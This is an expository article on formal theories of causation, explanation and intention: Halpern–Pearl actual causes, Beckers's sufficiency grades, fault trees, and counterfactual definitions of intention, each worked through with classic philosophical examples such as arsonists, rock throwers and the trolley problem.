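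The practical defence is less convincing for variables that nobody can change. Genotype seems to have affected who got lung cancer long before anyone thought of gene therapy. Heckerman and Shachter reply that the decisions need not be feasible, so we can imagine one that alters genotype and define causes with respect to it. This makes the account more general, but the causes then depend on which decision we imagine, since a therapy with side effects gives different causes from one without them.

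The computer scientist Judea Pearl instead takes interventions as basic. Heckerman and Shachter object that we need causal knowledge to recognise an intervention. Suppose we make someone wealthy by giving them money they know is stolen. If they do not care where it came from, the gift affects their happiness only through their wealth. If they do care, it also affects their happiness directly, so it is not an intervention on wealth alone. Heckerman and Shachter can express this difference with fixed sets, by asking whether happiness is in F(gift | wealth).

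Heckerman and Shachter start from judgements about what would have happened under another act in the same setting, which nobody can observe. They report that decision-makers are comfortable making such judgements. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, offer another way to find out what someone believes. They prove that if a person's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, those preferences can be represented by a causal model together with probabilities and utilities. The judgements are subjective in both approaches. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) calls Heckerman and Shachter's definition elegant but objects that they did not address how to choose using causal information, which limits the definition's scope without making it wrong.

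### Effects that fix their own causes

A more serious difficulty is that an effect can count as a cause of its own cause. In the coin example, the gambler wins exactly when the bet matches the coin, so matching and winning fix each other, and each counts as a cause of the other with respect to the bet. The same happens in the garage story. Bob's utility is 9 if he burns the garage and 0 if he does not, so his utility fixes the insurance payment, and {U} is a set of causes of I.

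Heckerman and Shachter reply that any uncertainty destroys the symmetry. If the person tossing the coin might cheat, so that the gambler loses even with a matching bet, then matching still fixes winning, but winning no longer fixes matching. This is the right answer for the coin, but uncertainty can give the wrong answer for the garage. If Bob's insurer may be bankrupt, the payment no longer fixes his utility, because without a payment his utility is −1 or 0 depending on what he does. His utility still fixes the payment, because in either setting we can tell from it what he did. So {U} still counts as a set of causes of I, but {I} no longer counts as a set of causes of U.

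Holding variables by intervention avoids this result. If we force U to 9, the payment still depends on whether Bob burns the garage, so U does not fix I.

Heckerman and Shachter can get the same answer by adding a decision that changes the effect separately. Suppose the insurer is solvent and Bob can also ask his aunt for a gift worth 9. Burning the garage without asking gives him a utility of 9 and an insurance payment. Asking without burning gives him the same utility but no payment, so {U} no longer fixes I. Alice's car still fixes I until we add a decision to wreck it without starting a fire.

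## Which minimal sets count as causes or explanations of what happened?

Heckerman and Shachter's causes depend on what the available decisions could bring about in any possible setting. After a fire or an accident, people usually ask the narrower question of which events that happened in the given setting were *actual causes* of the outcome.

Lawyers use the but-for test, by which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it first. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers, yet her throw surely caused it to shatter. The test also fails when two events happen and each is enough to produce the outcome. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who drop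 lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone would have burned down the whole forest, so neither passes the but-for test.

Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition of an actual cause covers both cases. They updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015.

### Three clauses, three versions

In all three versions, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these clauses:

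- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: the outcome depends on X, in a sense that differs between versions.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no proper subset of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 extends the but-for test. One changes X while holding some other variables fixed and checks whether the outcome still occurs. The variables held fixed form the *witness set*, W.

For the bottle, the model has to include whose rock hit. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if it shatters. The equations are:

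- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and otherwise 0

Every variable is actually 1 except BH, which is 0.

In the 2001 version, W can be held at any values, and AC2 has two parts. Part (a) requires that some other value of X prevents the outcome while W is held at those values. Part (b) requires that the actual value of X still produces the outcome with W held at the same values, even if any of the remaining variables are also set back to their actual values.

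Suzy's throw passes because, if we hold BT at 0, the bottle shatters if and only if she throws. Billy's throw fails. Holding ST at 0 satisfies part (a), since the bottle then stays whole unless Billy throws. But part (b) lets us set BH back to its actual value, 0, and then the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. No other witness set works for his throw either.

Part (b) is a sufficiency clause. Without it, the 2001 version would count unrelated events as causes. A dog's barking, for example, would pass part (a), because holding SH and BH at 0 keeps the bottle whole whatever else changes.

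Even with part (b), the 2001 version counts some events that did nothing as causes. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. The prisoner dies if A loads and B shoots, or if C shoots. If we imagine that B shot and C did not, the death depends on A's loading the gun, so the loading counts as a cause. The 2005 version blocks this by requiring part (b) to hold even when we stop holding some of the variables in W fixed. If we stop holding B's action fixed but still hold C at not shooting, B does not shoot and the prisoner survives, so part (b) fails.

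The 2015 version is simpler. It lets us hold variables only at their actual values, and it drops part (b), which would be redundant because if X and W all have their actual values, nothing has changed and the outcome occurs. To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, we hold BH at 0, since Billy's rock did not hit. If she does not throw, neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole. No choice of variables to hold fixed makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits whether he throws or not.

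In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) use a loan decision to defend holding some variables fixed while changing others. This may seem arbitrary when it means supposing that Billy's accurate throw misses even when Suzy does nothing. In the loan example, an applicant's gender may affect the decision through salary and through prejudice about who repays. To find the effect through salary alone, one changes gender while holding fixed the lender's view of the applicant's reliability.

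### When is a cause more than one event?

Let M1 and M2 be 1 if the first and second arsonists drop their matches. In the 2001 and 2005 versions, each match is a cause by itself, because the fire depends on it if we hold the other variable at 0. The 2015 version lets us hold variables only at their actual values, and both were actually 1. Changing either one alone leaves the forest burning, but changing both prevents the fire. So {M1, M2} is the cause, and each match is only *part of a cause*.

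| Event | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | cause | cause | cause |
| Billy's throw | no | no | no |
| Loading the gun that B never fires | cause | no | no |
| One match, where either is enough | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| One match, where both are needed | cause | cause | cause |

In the 2001 version, every cause is a single event, as Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved. To see why, we can suppose that a pair {X1, X2} meets AC2. We add X2 to the witness set and hold it at its alternative value. If the actual value of X1 still produces the outcome in the way part (b) requires, X1 is a cause by itself. If not, the outcome fails to occur when we return certain other variables to their actual values. When we hold those variables and X1 at their actual values, the outcome depends on X2, so X2 is a cause by itself. Either way, the pair is not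 minimal, so AC3 rules it out.

This argument can fail in the 2005 version, where part (b) must still hold when held variables are released. Halpern showed in 2008 that some causes in that version contain several events. The argument does not work in the 2015 version because it holds X2 at a value that X2 did not actually have, which that version does not allow.

When the witness set is empty, the 2015 version requires a minimal set of events whose reversal would have prevented the outcome, like the minimal sets of switches that turn off the lamp. If either match alone is enough to produce the outcome, the only such set is {M1, M2}. If both matches are needed, the sets are {M1} and {M2}.

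### Is each arsonist a cause?

One argument for the 2015 verdict is that it distinguishes the two forests. Under the older versions, each match is a cause whether one match was enough or both were needed, but that difference matters to anyone asking what would have prevented the fire.

The restriction to actual values also excludes some implausible causes. In an example Halpern takes from Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are at −1. It seems clear that B and C keep the lamp on and that A contributes nothing. The older versions still count A as a cause, because the lamp would depend on A if B were at 1. In the 2015 version, A is neither a cause nor part of one.

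One objection is that it sounds wrong to say that neither arsonist caused the fire. Halpern replies that what we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to parts of causes in his definition, and he later suggested treating "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms. Each arsonist's match then counts as a cause, but so do some things that most people would not call causes. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard has put an antidote in it anyway. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. But the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if either match falls, and in each story both conditions hold. The antidote is therefore part of a cause in the same sense as each match.

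No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can treat these stories differently. Halpern therefore adds a ranking of situations by how *normal* they are, which he developed with Hitchcock, and ignores imagined situations that are not at least as normal as the actual one. This rules out the situation where the coffee contains poison and no antidote, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. The matches still count as causes, because a forest without arsonists is surely at least as normal as one with them.

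Beckers discusses a harder case, which Rosenberg and Glymour raised as an objection. A gang leader orders an obedient member to join him in shooting someone. Both shoot, and either shot would have been fatal. If the leader had not acted, the member would not have shot either, and the victim would have lived. The leader's action is therefore a cause by itself. AC3 then rules out the pair of actions as a cause, so the member's action is not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable".

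The modeller can change the verdict by adding a variable, as Halpern does for the forest fire. Let K be 1 if the leader's shot alone kills the victim, which happens when the leader shoots and the member does not. The victim then dies if the member shoots or K = 1. Since K was actually 0, we may hold it at 0, and the victim then survives if the member does not shoot. So the member's shot is a cause.

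Halpern sees this sensitivity as a strength, because someone who includes such a variable evidently cares how the outcome came about. But the choice of variables can single out one culprit. If we add a variable for whether the second match burned the forest alone, but no matching variable for the first, then the first match becomes a cause by itself and the second is not part of any cause. A jury would want a reason for including only one of these variables.

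### Building causes out of sufficient sets

Beckers thinks that the successive versions of AC2 patched counterexamples and lost sight of an older idea, close to Mackie's, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. To make the idea precise, he distinguishes three grades of sufficiency:

- An event is *weakly sufficient* for an outcome if forcing the event produces the outcome when all other variables follow their equations.
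- It is *directly sufficient* if forcing it produces the outcome whatever values the other variables take.
- It is *strongly sufficient* if a chain of directly sufficient steps leads from it to the outcome.

Each grade can apply to every setting or only to the actual one. For the shattering of the bottle in every setting, the grades are:

| Event | Weakly sufficient? | Strongly sufficient? | Directly sufficient? |
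|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's rock hits | yes | yes | yes |
| Suzy throws | yes | yes | no |
| Billy throws | yes | no | no |

Suzy's throw is not directly sufficient for the shattering, because something could stop her rock on the way. But her throw is directly sufficient for a hit, and a hit is directly sufficient for the shattering. Billy's throw is weakly sufficient for the shattering, since the bottle shatters whether Suzy throws or not. But no chain of guaranteed steps leads from his throw to the shattering, because whether his rock hits depends on hers. Weak sufficiency in every setting therefore cannot distinguish a cause from its backup.

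"Necessary" can also mean either that the set is no longer sufficient if we remove the event, or that it is no longer sufficient if we replace the event with an alternative. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Flipping the switch guarantees that the train takes the right-hand track, which guarantees that it arrives. If we remove the flip and say nothing about the switch, no guaranteed chain remains, so the flip looks necessary. If we replace it with not flipping, the train takes the left-hand track and arrives anyway, so replacement gives the sensible answer that the flip was not necessary.

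Combining six kinds of sufficiency with two of necessity yields twelve definitions of an actual cause. Beckers proves that the one combining weak sufficiency in the actual setting with replacement is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version. The two older versions match none of the twelve. Beckers prefers the definition that combines strong sufficiency with replacement. Under it, each arsonist is a cause on their own, and so is the obedient gang member, because a single match or shot is sufficient and its absence is not.

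Beckers also supports his choice with a voting example. Five people on a ranch decide whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, they decide. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first decides. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote against it, so everyone goes. In the 2015 version, the third person's vote against the round-up is part of a cause of everyone going. If the second and third had both switched their votes, the majority would have kept everyone at home, but if only one of them had switched, everyone would still have gone.

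Beckers says that his definition counts only the first two votes as causes, but this appears to be a mistake. The votes of the first, third, fourth and fifth people guarantee the round-up however the second person votes. If the third person switches, those four votes no longer guarantee it, because the second person could then create a majority against. So the third vote is a necessary element of a sufficient set.

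Beckers's definition has an odd consequence of its own, which he illustrates with an abstract model. A concrete version might be a traveller who takes the train if it is running, and otherwise takes a taxi if it is raining and cycles if it is dry. The traveller arrives in every case. A running train is enough to guarantee one means of transport, and through it the arrival, whereas without a train the means depends on the weather. By Beckers's definition, the running of the train is therefore a cause of the arrival. If the traveller always took a taxi when there was no train, the running of the train would not be a cause. Beckers finds either answer plausible for his model, but it is hard to see why adding a second fallback should make the train a cause.

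### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers have long used minimal sufficient sets to ask what could go wrong with a system. They draw a *fault tree*, which breaks a failure down into *basic events* joined by AND and OR gates. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of a lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. Members of the public can watch an underwater camera and ring a virtual doorbell, or the operator can notice the fish directly. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act.

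A *minimal cut set* is a minimal set of basic events that makes the system fail. This system has two, {electricity} and {public, operator}. They describe ways the system could fail, whereas an actual cause is a cause of a failure that has happened.

Suppose all three basic events occur. Caltais and colleagues prove that in the 2001 and 2005 versions, every member of every minimal cut set that has occurred is a cause, so each of the three events is one. In the 2015 version, the causes made up of basic events are {electricity, public} and {electricity, operator}. These are the minimal hitting sets for the two cut sets, and so the minimal sets of repairs that would have let the lock open. Witness sets don't change these causes, because a repair never makes another part of a fault tree fail, and holding a failed part at its actual value can only stop a repair from working.

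If only the public and the operator fail, each failure passes the but-for test and all three versions agree.

The older versions can also count basic events as causes when they belong to no minimal cut set. Suppose a lock fails if its motor stops or its control signal is lost. The motor stops if the power fails or the motor breaks, and the signal is lost if the power fails and a backup battery is flat. The battery never affects whether the lock works, because a power failure stops the motor anyway. But if the power fails while the battery is flat, the 2001 and 2005 versions count the flat battery as a cause, because the lock depends on the battery when we hold the motor at "running" despite the power failure. If the modeller connects the power failure and the broken motor directly to the top gate, with no separate event for the motor's stopping, the battery is no longer a cause, although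 the lock fails in the same circumstances. Caltais and colleagues regard such differences as useful, since the intermediate events are real and engineers can intervene on them.

VanderWeele and Robins similarly add minimal sufficient sets to ordinary causal graphs, giving each set a node between its members and the outcome. These nodes help show how causes are correlated among cases with the same outcome. Suppose the Utrecht lock loses power only if the mains and a generator both fail, and the four basic events are independent. On days when the lock works, neither sufficient set has occurred. If we then learn that the public failed to act, we can infer that the operator did not fail, but we learn nothing about the generator. On days when the lock fails, at least one set has occurred, so if we learn that the generator worked, we can infer that the public and the operator both failed.

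### Minimality as logical weakness

In all these definitions, a cause is a list of events joined by "and", and minimality means that the list has no unnecessary members. Halpern and Pass also allow other statements as causes, including statements with "or", so they need a different definition of minimality. A statement A′ is *weaker* than A if A implies A′ but A′ does not imply A. Their version of AC3 requires that no weaker statement from a chosen class passes the test for a cause.

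For lists of events joined by "and", this is the same as removing members, because dropping an event from such a list weakens it. Halpern and Pass prove that their definition agrees with the 2015 version if the class contains only such lists.

Allowing statements with "or" can change the results. "At least one match fell" is weaker than "both matches fell", and it passes the test, because if it were false there would have been no fire. If the class includes it, it replaces the pair as the cause of the forest fire, which is perhaps what an investigator would say. But "at least one match fell or someone sneezed" is even weaker and also passes. Seeking the weakest statement therefore removes irrelevant events from "and" statements but adds them to "or" statements. Strevens had the same problem with "either a rock or a sonic boom", and the remedy in both cases is to restrict which alternatives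 one may combine.

We must also restrict which statements we hold fixed. Suppose A and the outcome both happened. Then "A happened or the outcome did not" is true. If we hold that statement fixed and suppose that A did not happen, then the outcome did not happen either. Without a restriction, anything that happened would therefore count as a cause of any outcome that happened. Halpern and Pass leave the class of permitted statements as a parameter for this reason, and they are still studying how the choice affects the definition.

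Their approach does not require structural equations, only an account of what would have been true if something else had been true. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, likewise prove that one can state Halpern's definition without interventions.

The change matters when an event has many alternatives. In one example, Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a secret 100-digit code, and it explodes. In the 2015 version, his running away is a cause because he could have entered the right code instead. If Halpern and Pass permit only "and" lists, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered if he had stayed, so his running away is not a cause unless he knew the code. They find this more reasonable than the 2015 answer for a 100-digit code, but not for a one-digit code,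 which he could have found by trying.

Minimality does not rule out far-fetched causes, because a single far-fetched cause is already minimal. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, give the example of a robot that pushes a block from position 50 to position 52 while an obstacle sits far behind it at position 20. Because the obstacle could have been in front of the block, its position counts as a cause of the successful push, as does the position of every other object in the room.

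Chuck and colleagues respond by applying minimality to all possible states at once. They divide the states into regions and assign each region the variables that the outcome depends on there. To compare divisions, they multiply each region's size by its number of variables, add up the results, and choose the division with the smallest total. When the obstacle is well out of the way, the state falls in a region whose only variable is the robot's position, so the obstacle is not a cause.

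### Explanations and what the hearer knows

An explanation has to tell someone something new. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. His job explains the illness to someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer but doesn't know where he worked. Someone who already knows about his job needs to be told that asbestos causes lung cancer.

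When the hearer knows the equations but not the setting, Halpern and Pearl represent the hearer's knowledge by the set K of settings that the hearer thinks possible. X = x is an *explanation* of an outcome relative to K if:

- EX1: the outcome occurs in every setting in K.
- EX2: in every setting in K where X = x holds, X = x meets AC1 and AC2.
- EX3: no proper subset of X meets EX2.
- EX4: X = x is false in some setting in K and true in another.

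EX1 means that the hearer knows the outcome occurred, and EX4 that the explanation is possible but not yet known.

Suppose the forest has burned, and the hearer considers three settings possible: only the first arsonist dropped a match and lightning struck, only the second arsonist dropped a match and lightning struck, or both arsonists dropped matches and there was no lightning. If both matches are needed, the first match alone does not explain the fire, because lightning was responsible in the first setting. Only the two matches together explain it. If either match is enough, each explains the fire alone.

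The verdicts on explanations reverse the 2015 verdicts on causes. If either match is enough, the pair is the cause but each match is an explanation. If both are needed, each match is a cause but only the pair is an explanation. The reversal makes sense because undoing a cause prevents the outcome, as with the switches that darken the lamp, while an explanation is more like a set of switches that guarantees light.

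Halpern and Pass set out a later version of the definition that makes the guarantee explicit. It requires that forcing X = x produces the outcome in every setting in K, which is weak sufficiency restricted to those settings. It also requires that at least one member of X is part of a cause wherever X = x and the outcome both hold.

That member can differ from one setting to another. Suppose a hearer knows that Suzy threw, but not whether Billy did or, if so, whose rock arrived first. Neither throw alone is an explanation of the broken bottle, since the other person's rock may have arrived first. "Suzy and Billy both threw" is an explanation, even though only one throw broke the bottle in each setting where both threw.

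People often accept less than a full explanation. If Victoria comes back tanned from the Canary Islands, most of us would say the holiday explains the tan. The holiday alone doesn't meet Halpern and Pearl's definition of an explanation, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have visited a tanning salon. The full explanation is that she went and it was sunny. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a *partial explanation* and measure its *goodness* by the probability that it was a cause, in the sense of EX2, given that she went. If the hearer thinks it was sunny with probability 0.9, given the tan and the trip, the goodness is 0.9.

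Some outcomes have no full explanation, because an explanation can contain only endogenous variables. For example, a television may lose its picture because of a faulty tube or for reasons that nobody has identified. If the modeller treats those unidentified reasons as a background factor, there may be no full explanation, but there is one if the modeller represents them with a named endogenous variable. Halpern and Pearl compare adding such a variable to attributing mysterious events to gods or naming a cluster of symptoms.

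An explanation needs more than high goodness to be useful. If the hearer thinks it barely possible that the forest burned without oxygen, the presence of oxygen is a very good partial explanation of the fire. But it has little *explanatory power*. Halpern and Pearl measure this by the probability, before anyone knew of the fire, that oxygen would cause one, given that it was present. An arsonist's match has much more power but is less likely to have been there. Halpern and Pearl offer no rule for weighing power against probability.

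## How does a minimal set show what an agent intended?

We can fully explain a fire without knowing why the arsonist lit it. To identify what the arsonist was trying to achieve, we need to separate the effects they aimed at from those they only foresaw. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) gives the example of smoking, which produces both pleasure and lung damage. Smokers know about the damage but smoke for the pleasure. They would quit if cigarettes stopped giving them pleasure, but not if cigarettes stopped damaging their lungs.

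### Guaranteeing the result

One can also test for intent by adding an effect to the alternative instead of removing it from the chosen action. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 5 to a smoker and the lung damage is worth −3, so smoking is worth 2 and quitting 0. If the smoker could have the pleasure without cigarettes, quitting would be worth 5 and there would be no reason to smoke. If the lung damage were going to happen anyway, quitting would be worth −3 and smoking would still be better. Under both tests, the pleasure is the intended effect. The tests agree whenever an effect adds a fixed amount to utility and nothing else depends on it, because subtracting that amount from one action's utility changes the difference between the two as much as adding it to the other's.

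Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, take effects away. They define an intention as a minimal set of foreseen results whose removal from an influence diagram would change the optimal policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner guarantee effects instead. Their definition needs two expected utilities, which use the agent's own probabilities for the settings and the agent's own preferences:

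- EU(a) is the expected utility of the chosen action a.
- EU(a′; O′ as under a) is the expected utility of another action a′ if, in every setting, an intervention gives the variables in O′ the values they would have had under a.

The *reference set* REF(a) contains the alternatives to compare with a. An agent who does a *intends to affect* the variables O if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

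1. EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; O′ as under a) for at least one a′ in REF(a).
2. No proper subset of O′ meets condition 1.

In the garage story, holding the insurance payment (I) fixed meets condition 1, but holding the damage to the car (C) fixed does not. The pair {I, C} meets condition 1 but fails condition 2, so Bob intends to affect the payment and not the car.

Condition 2 has to cover every proper subset of O′, including those that leave out O. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, restates it to cover only the subsets that contain O. If O is {C} and O′ is {I, C}, the only proper subset that contains C is {C} itself, which fails condition 1. With Ashton's wording, {I, C} would therefore count as minimal, and Bob would intend to affect the car.

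Because the probabilities are the agent's own, a person does not intend what they do not know they are doing. Ward and colleagues retell a well-known case in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian is a stranger, so running him over does not bring about the uncle's death, and Louis did not intend to kill his uncle in that way.

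### Two deaths and one bomb

In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is going to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. If the chance of jail is 10%, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80.

In a second version, Louis wants both of them dead, and each death is worth 50. Planting the bomb is again worth 80. The table gives the value of not planting it when we guarantee one or both deaths anyway.

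| Deaths guaranteed | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| both | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough to make not planting the bomb at least as good, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies and not whether Sibella does. In the second version, neither death is enough alone. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Guaranteeing both deaths does make not planting the bomb at least as good, so the two deaths form a minimal set. Because the definition allows O′ to be larger than O, each death counts as part of this set, and Louis intends to affect both. If the definition considered each death separately, it would imply that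 he intended neither.

Ashton describes the same problem for a bomber with two insurance policies, either of which would be reason enough to act. Ashton's restatement of the 2015 definition applies to one variable at a time, so neither payout counts as intended.

Whether Louis intends to affect the pair depends on the chance of jail. If it rises to 30%, planting the bomb is worth only 40. Each death is then enough by itself, since 50 is more than 40, so the pair is no longer minimal. By the definition, Louis now intends to affect Rufus's fate and intends to affect Sibella's, but does not intend to affect the two together. That sounds odd, but philosophers disagree about *agglomeration*, the principle that someone who intends each of two things must also intend both. One objection, noted in *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), is that the principle seems to push everyone towards one huge intention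 made up of all their others.

### Compared with what?

A philanthropist, Daniel, can fund one of two programmes or do nothing. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. Programme 1 is therefore worth 8, and he chooses it. He seems to intend to help both schools and clinics.

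| Held as under programme 1 | Value of programme 2 | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, the schools pass alone, because with 5 schools guaranteed, programme 2 would be worth 9. The clinics do not pass alone, and the pair is not minimal, so Daniel intends to affect only the schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither the schools nor the clinics pass alone, and Daniel intends to affect both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer and recommend restricting the reference set, often to a default action such as doing nothing.

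The first answer is correct as an explanation of why Daniel chose programme 1 over programme 2. Another of their examples also depends on which alternative the choice is compared with. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken one that pays the same and pleases his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2 and the work itself −1. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

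What an agent intended depends on which alternatives we compare the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that this leaves room for ad hoc choices. They suggest that the set of alternatives, called the reference set, should contain the actions that seem appropriate from various points of view, including society's. In their example, someone can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. He values each life at 10. Any rescue lowers the value of the outcome by 1, and saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which lowers it by another 10.5. He saves George, which is worth 9, rather than Tom and Jim, which is worth 8.5. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends to save George but not to protect his shoes. If we add the rescue of Tom and Jim, which most people would think he ought to have chosen, he also intends to protect his shoes, because guaranteeing them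 would raise the value of that rescue to 19, above the 9 for saving George.

This is surely the right verdict if he thought about saving Tom and Jim and decided against it because of the shoes. But in that case the rescue belongs in the reference set because he considered it, regardless of what society expects. If he never thought of it, society's view does not make it part of his reasons. A rule that includes every option the agent considered would handle this case, but it would bring back the problem with Daniel, who presumably considered both programmes.

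Ward and colleagues' definition, discussed below, can avoid this problem. It requires one alternative to become at least as good, and the natural reading is that minimality is relative to that same alternative. Daniel then intends to help schools and clinics because of the comparison with doing nothing, even if programme 2 is also in the reference set. But this reading makes far-fetched alternatives more troublesome. Suppose Bob could also have burned down his uninsured house, which would have left him worse off by 100, plus the usual 1 for the trouble. To make this as good as burning the garage, we must guarantee both that the house survives and that the insurer pays. So if burning the house is in the reference set, Bob counts as intentionally keeping his house standing by burning his garage. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version avoids this result as long as doing nothing is also in the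 set, because the payment is then enough by itself. Both definitions require someone to decide which alternatives are worth comparing.

### Means that are also ends

If a student studies for an exam, she gets good grades, which lead to a job. The grades are worth 10 to her, the job is worth another 10, and the effort of studying subtracts 1, so studying is worth 19 and not studying is worth 0. We expect her to intend both the good grades and the job.

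If we guarantee the job, not studying is worth 10, which is less than 19. If we guarantee the grades, the job follows, and not studying is worth 20. So {grades} passes and {job} fails. {grades, job} also passes, but it is not minimal because {grades} passes alone. By the definition, she intends to get good grades but does not intend to get a job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit Beckers with the example and this observation.

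The problem arises because the grades have value in themselves. If they had none, studying would be worth 9, and guaranteeing the job would make not studying worth 10. The student would then intend to affect the job as well as the grades. If the grades are worth g, studying is worth g + 9, and the job passes the test alone only if g is at most 1, the amount that studying itself subtracts. So she stops intending to get a job once she values her grades at more than 1, which is hard to accept.

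Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner respond by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. The 10 now comes from the accomplishment rather than from the grades. If we guarantee both the accomplishment and the job, not studying is worth 20. Guaranteeing only one of them is not enough, so the job belongs to a minimal set. Guaranteeing the grades alone is still enough, so she intends to affect them too.

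This gives the right answer, but it seems to depend on the student feeling a sense of accomplishment, and someone might want good grades without that feeling. A more general version of the repair avoids this by giving each source of utility its own variable, such as "the value of the grades". Guaranteeing that value together with the job makes not studying as good as studying, and again neither guarantee is enough alone. But the repair also shows that two models can match on what happens and how much the student likes it, yet imply different intentions.

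Ashton finds a similar problem in a case that English law reformers have used. A plane's owner plants a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone on board. The insurance is worth 100 to the owner, who would otherwise go shopping, which is worth 1. Ashton doesn't specify how much the deaths subtract from the value of planting the bomb. If they subtract 50, planting it is worth 50. If the payout were guaranteed either way, going shopping would be worth 101, more than planting the bomb, so the owner intends the payout.

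That calculation assigns a utility to a payout without an explosion, which is impossible in the story. Ashton asks whether the owner should get the 100 in such a case. If the money counts only when the plane has exploded, shopping still has a utility of 1 when the payout is guaranteed, so the payout fails the test for intention. Guaranteeing the explosion also guarantees the payout and gives shopping a utility of 51, so the explosion passes. The owner would then intend to blow up the plane but not to collect the insurance. Anyone who applies the definition must therefore choose utilities for situations that could never arise, and should give the money the same value however it came about.

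### Hitting without killing

In the *loop* version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main track before reaching the five people. Pulling the lever saves them only because the trolley hits a man on the loop and stops. Suppose saving the five has a utility of 5, the man's death has a utility of −1, and pulling the lever has a utility of −0.1 in itself, so the total utility of pulling it is 3.9. The model has variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops before it reaches the five. The first determines the other two.

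If we guarantee that the trolley hits the man, leaving the lever alone is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent intends to affect whether the trolley hits him. If we guarantee only his death, leaving the lever alone does not stop the trolley and is worth −1, so the agent does not intend to kill him. On an ordinary side track, where hitting the man does not help save the five, the agent intends neither to hit nor to kill him.

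If the modeller uses a single variable for being hit and dying, the death stops the trolley. Leaving the lever alone would then be worth 4 if the death were guaranteed, so the agent intends to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. That reply at least makes the verdict depend on what the agent can imagine rather than on the modeller's taste. But most people can imagine someone surviving a collision, so most people who pull the lever will not intend the death, even if they are certain it will happen.

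The distinction can excuse only a killer who has no use for the death itself. Louis cannot say that he meant only to blow Rufus up, because he inherits only if Rufus dies.

Some logics of intention cannot make this distinction. *Hyperintensional Intention* describes a recent proposal that treats an intention as a solution to the problem of what to do. Under this proposal, people need not intend everything their intentions entail, but they must still intend anything equivalent to what they intend. In the loop model, the man dies if and only if the trolley hits him, yet holding the hit fixed and holding the death fixed have different effects. Interventions can therefore separate two events that always occur together, if the modeller has given each its own variable.

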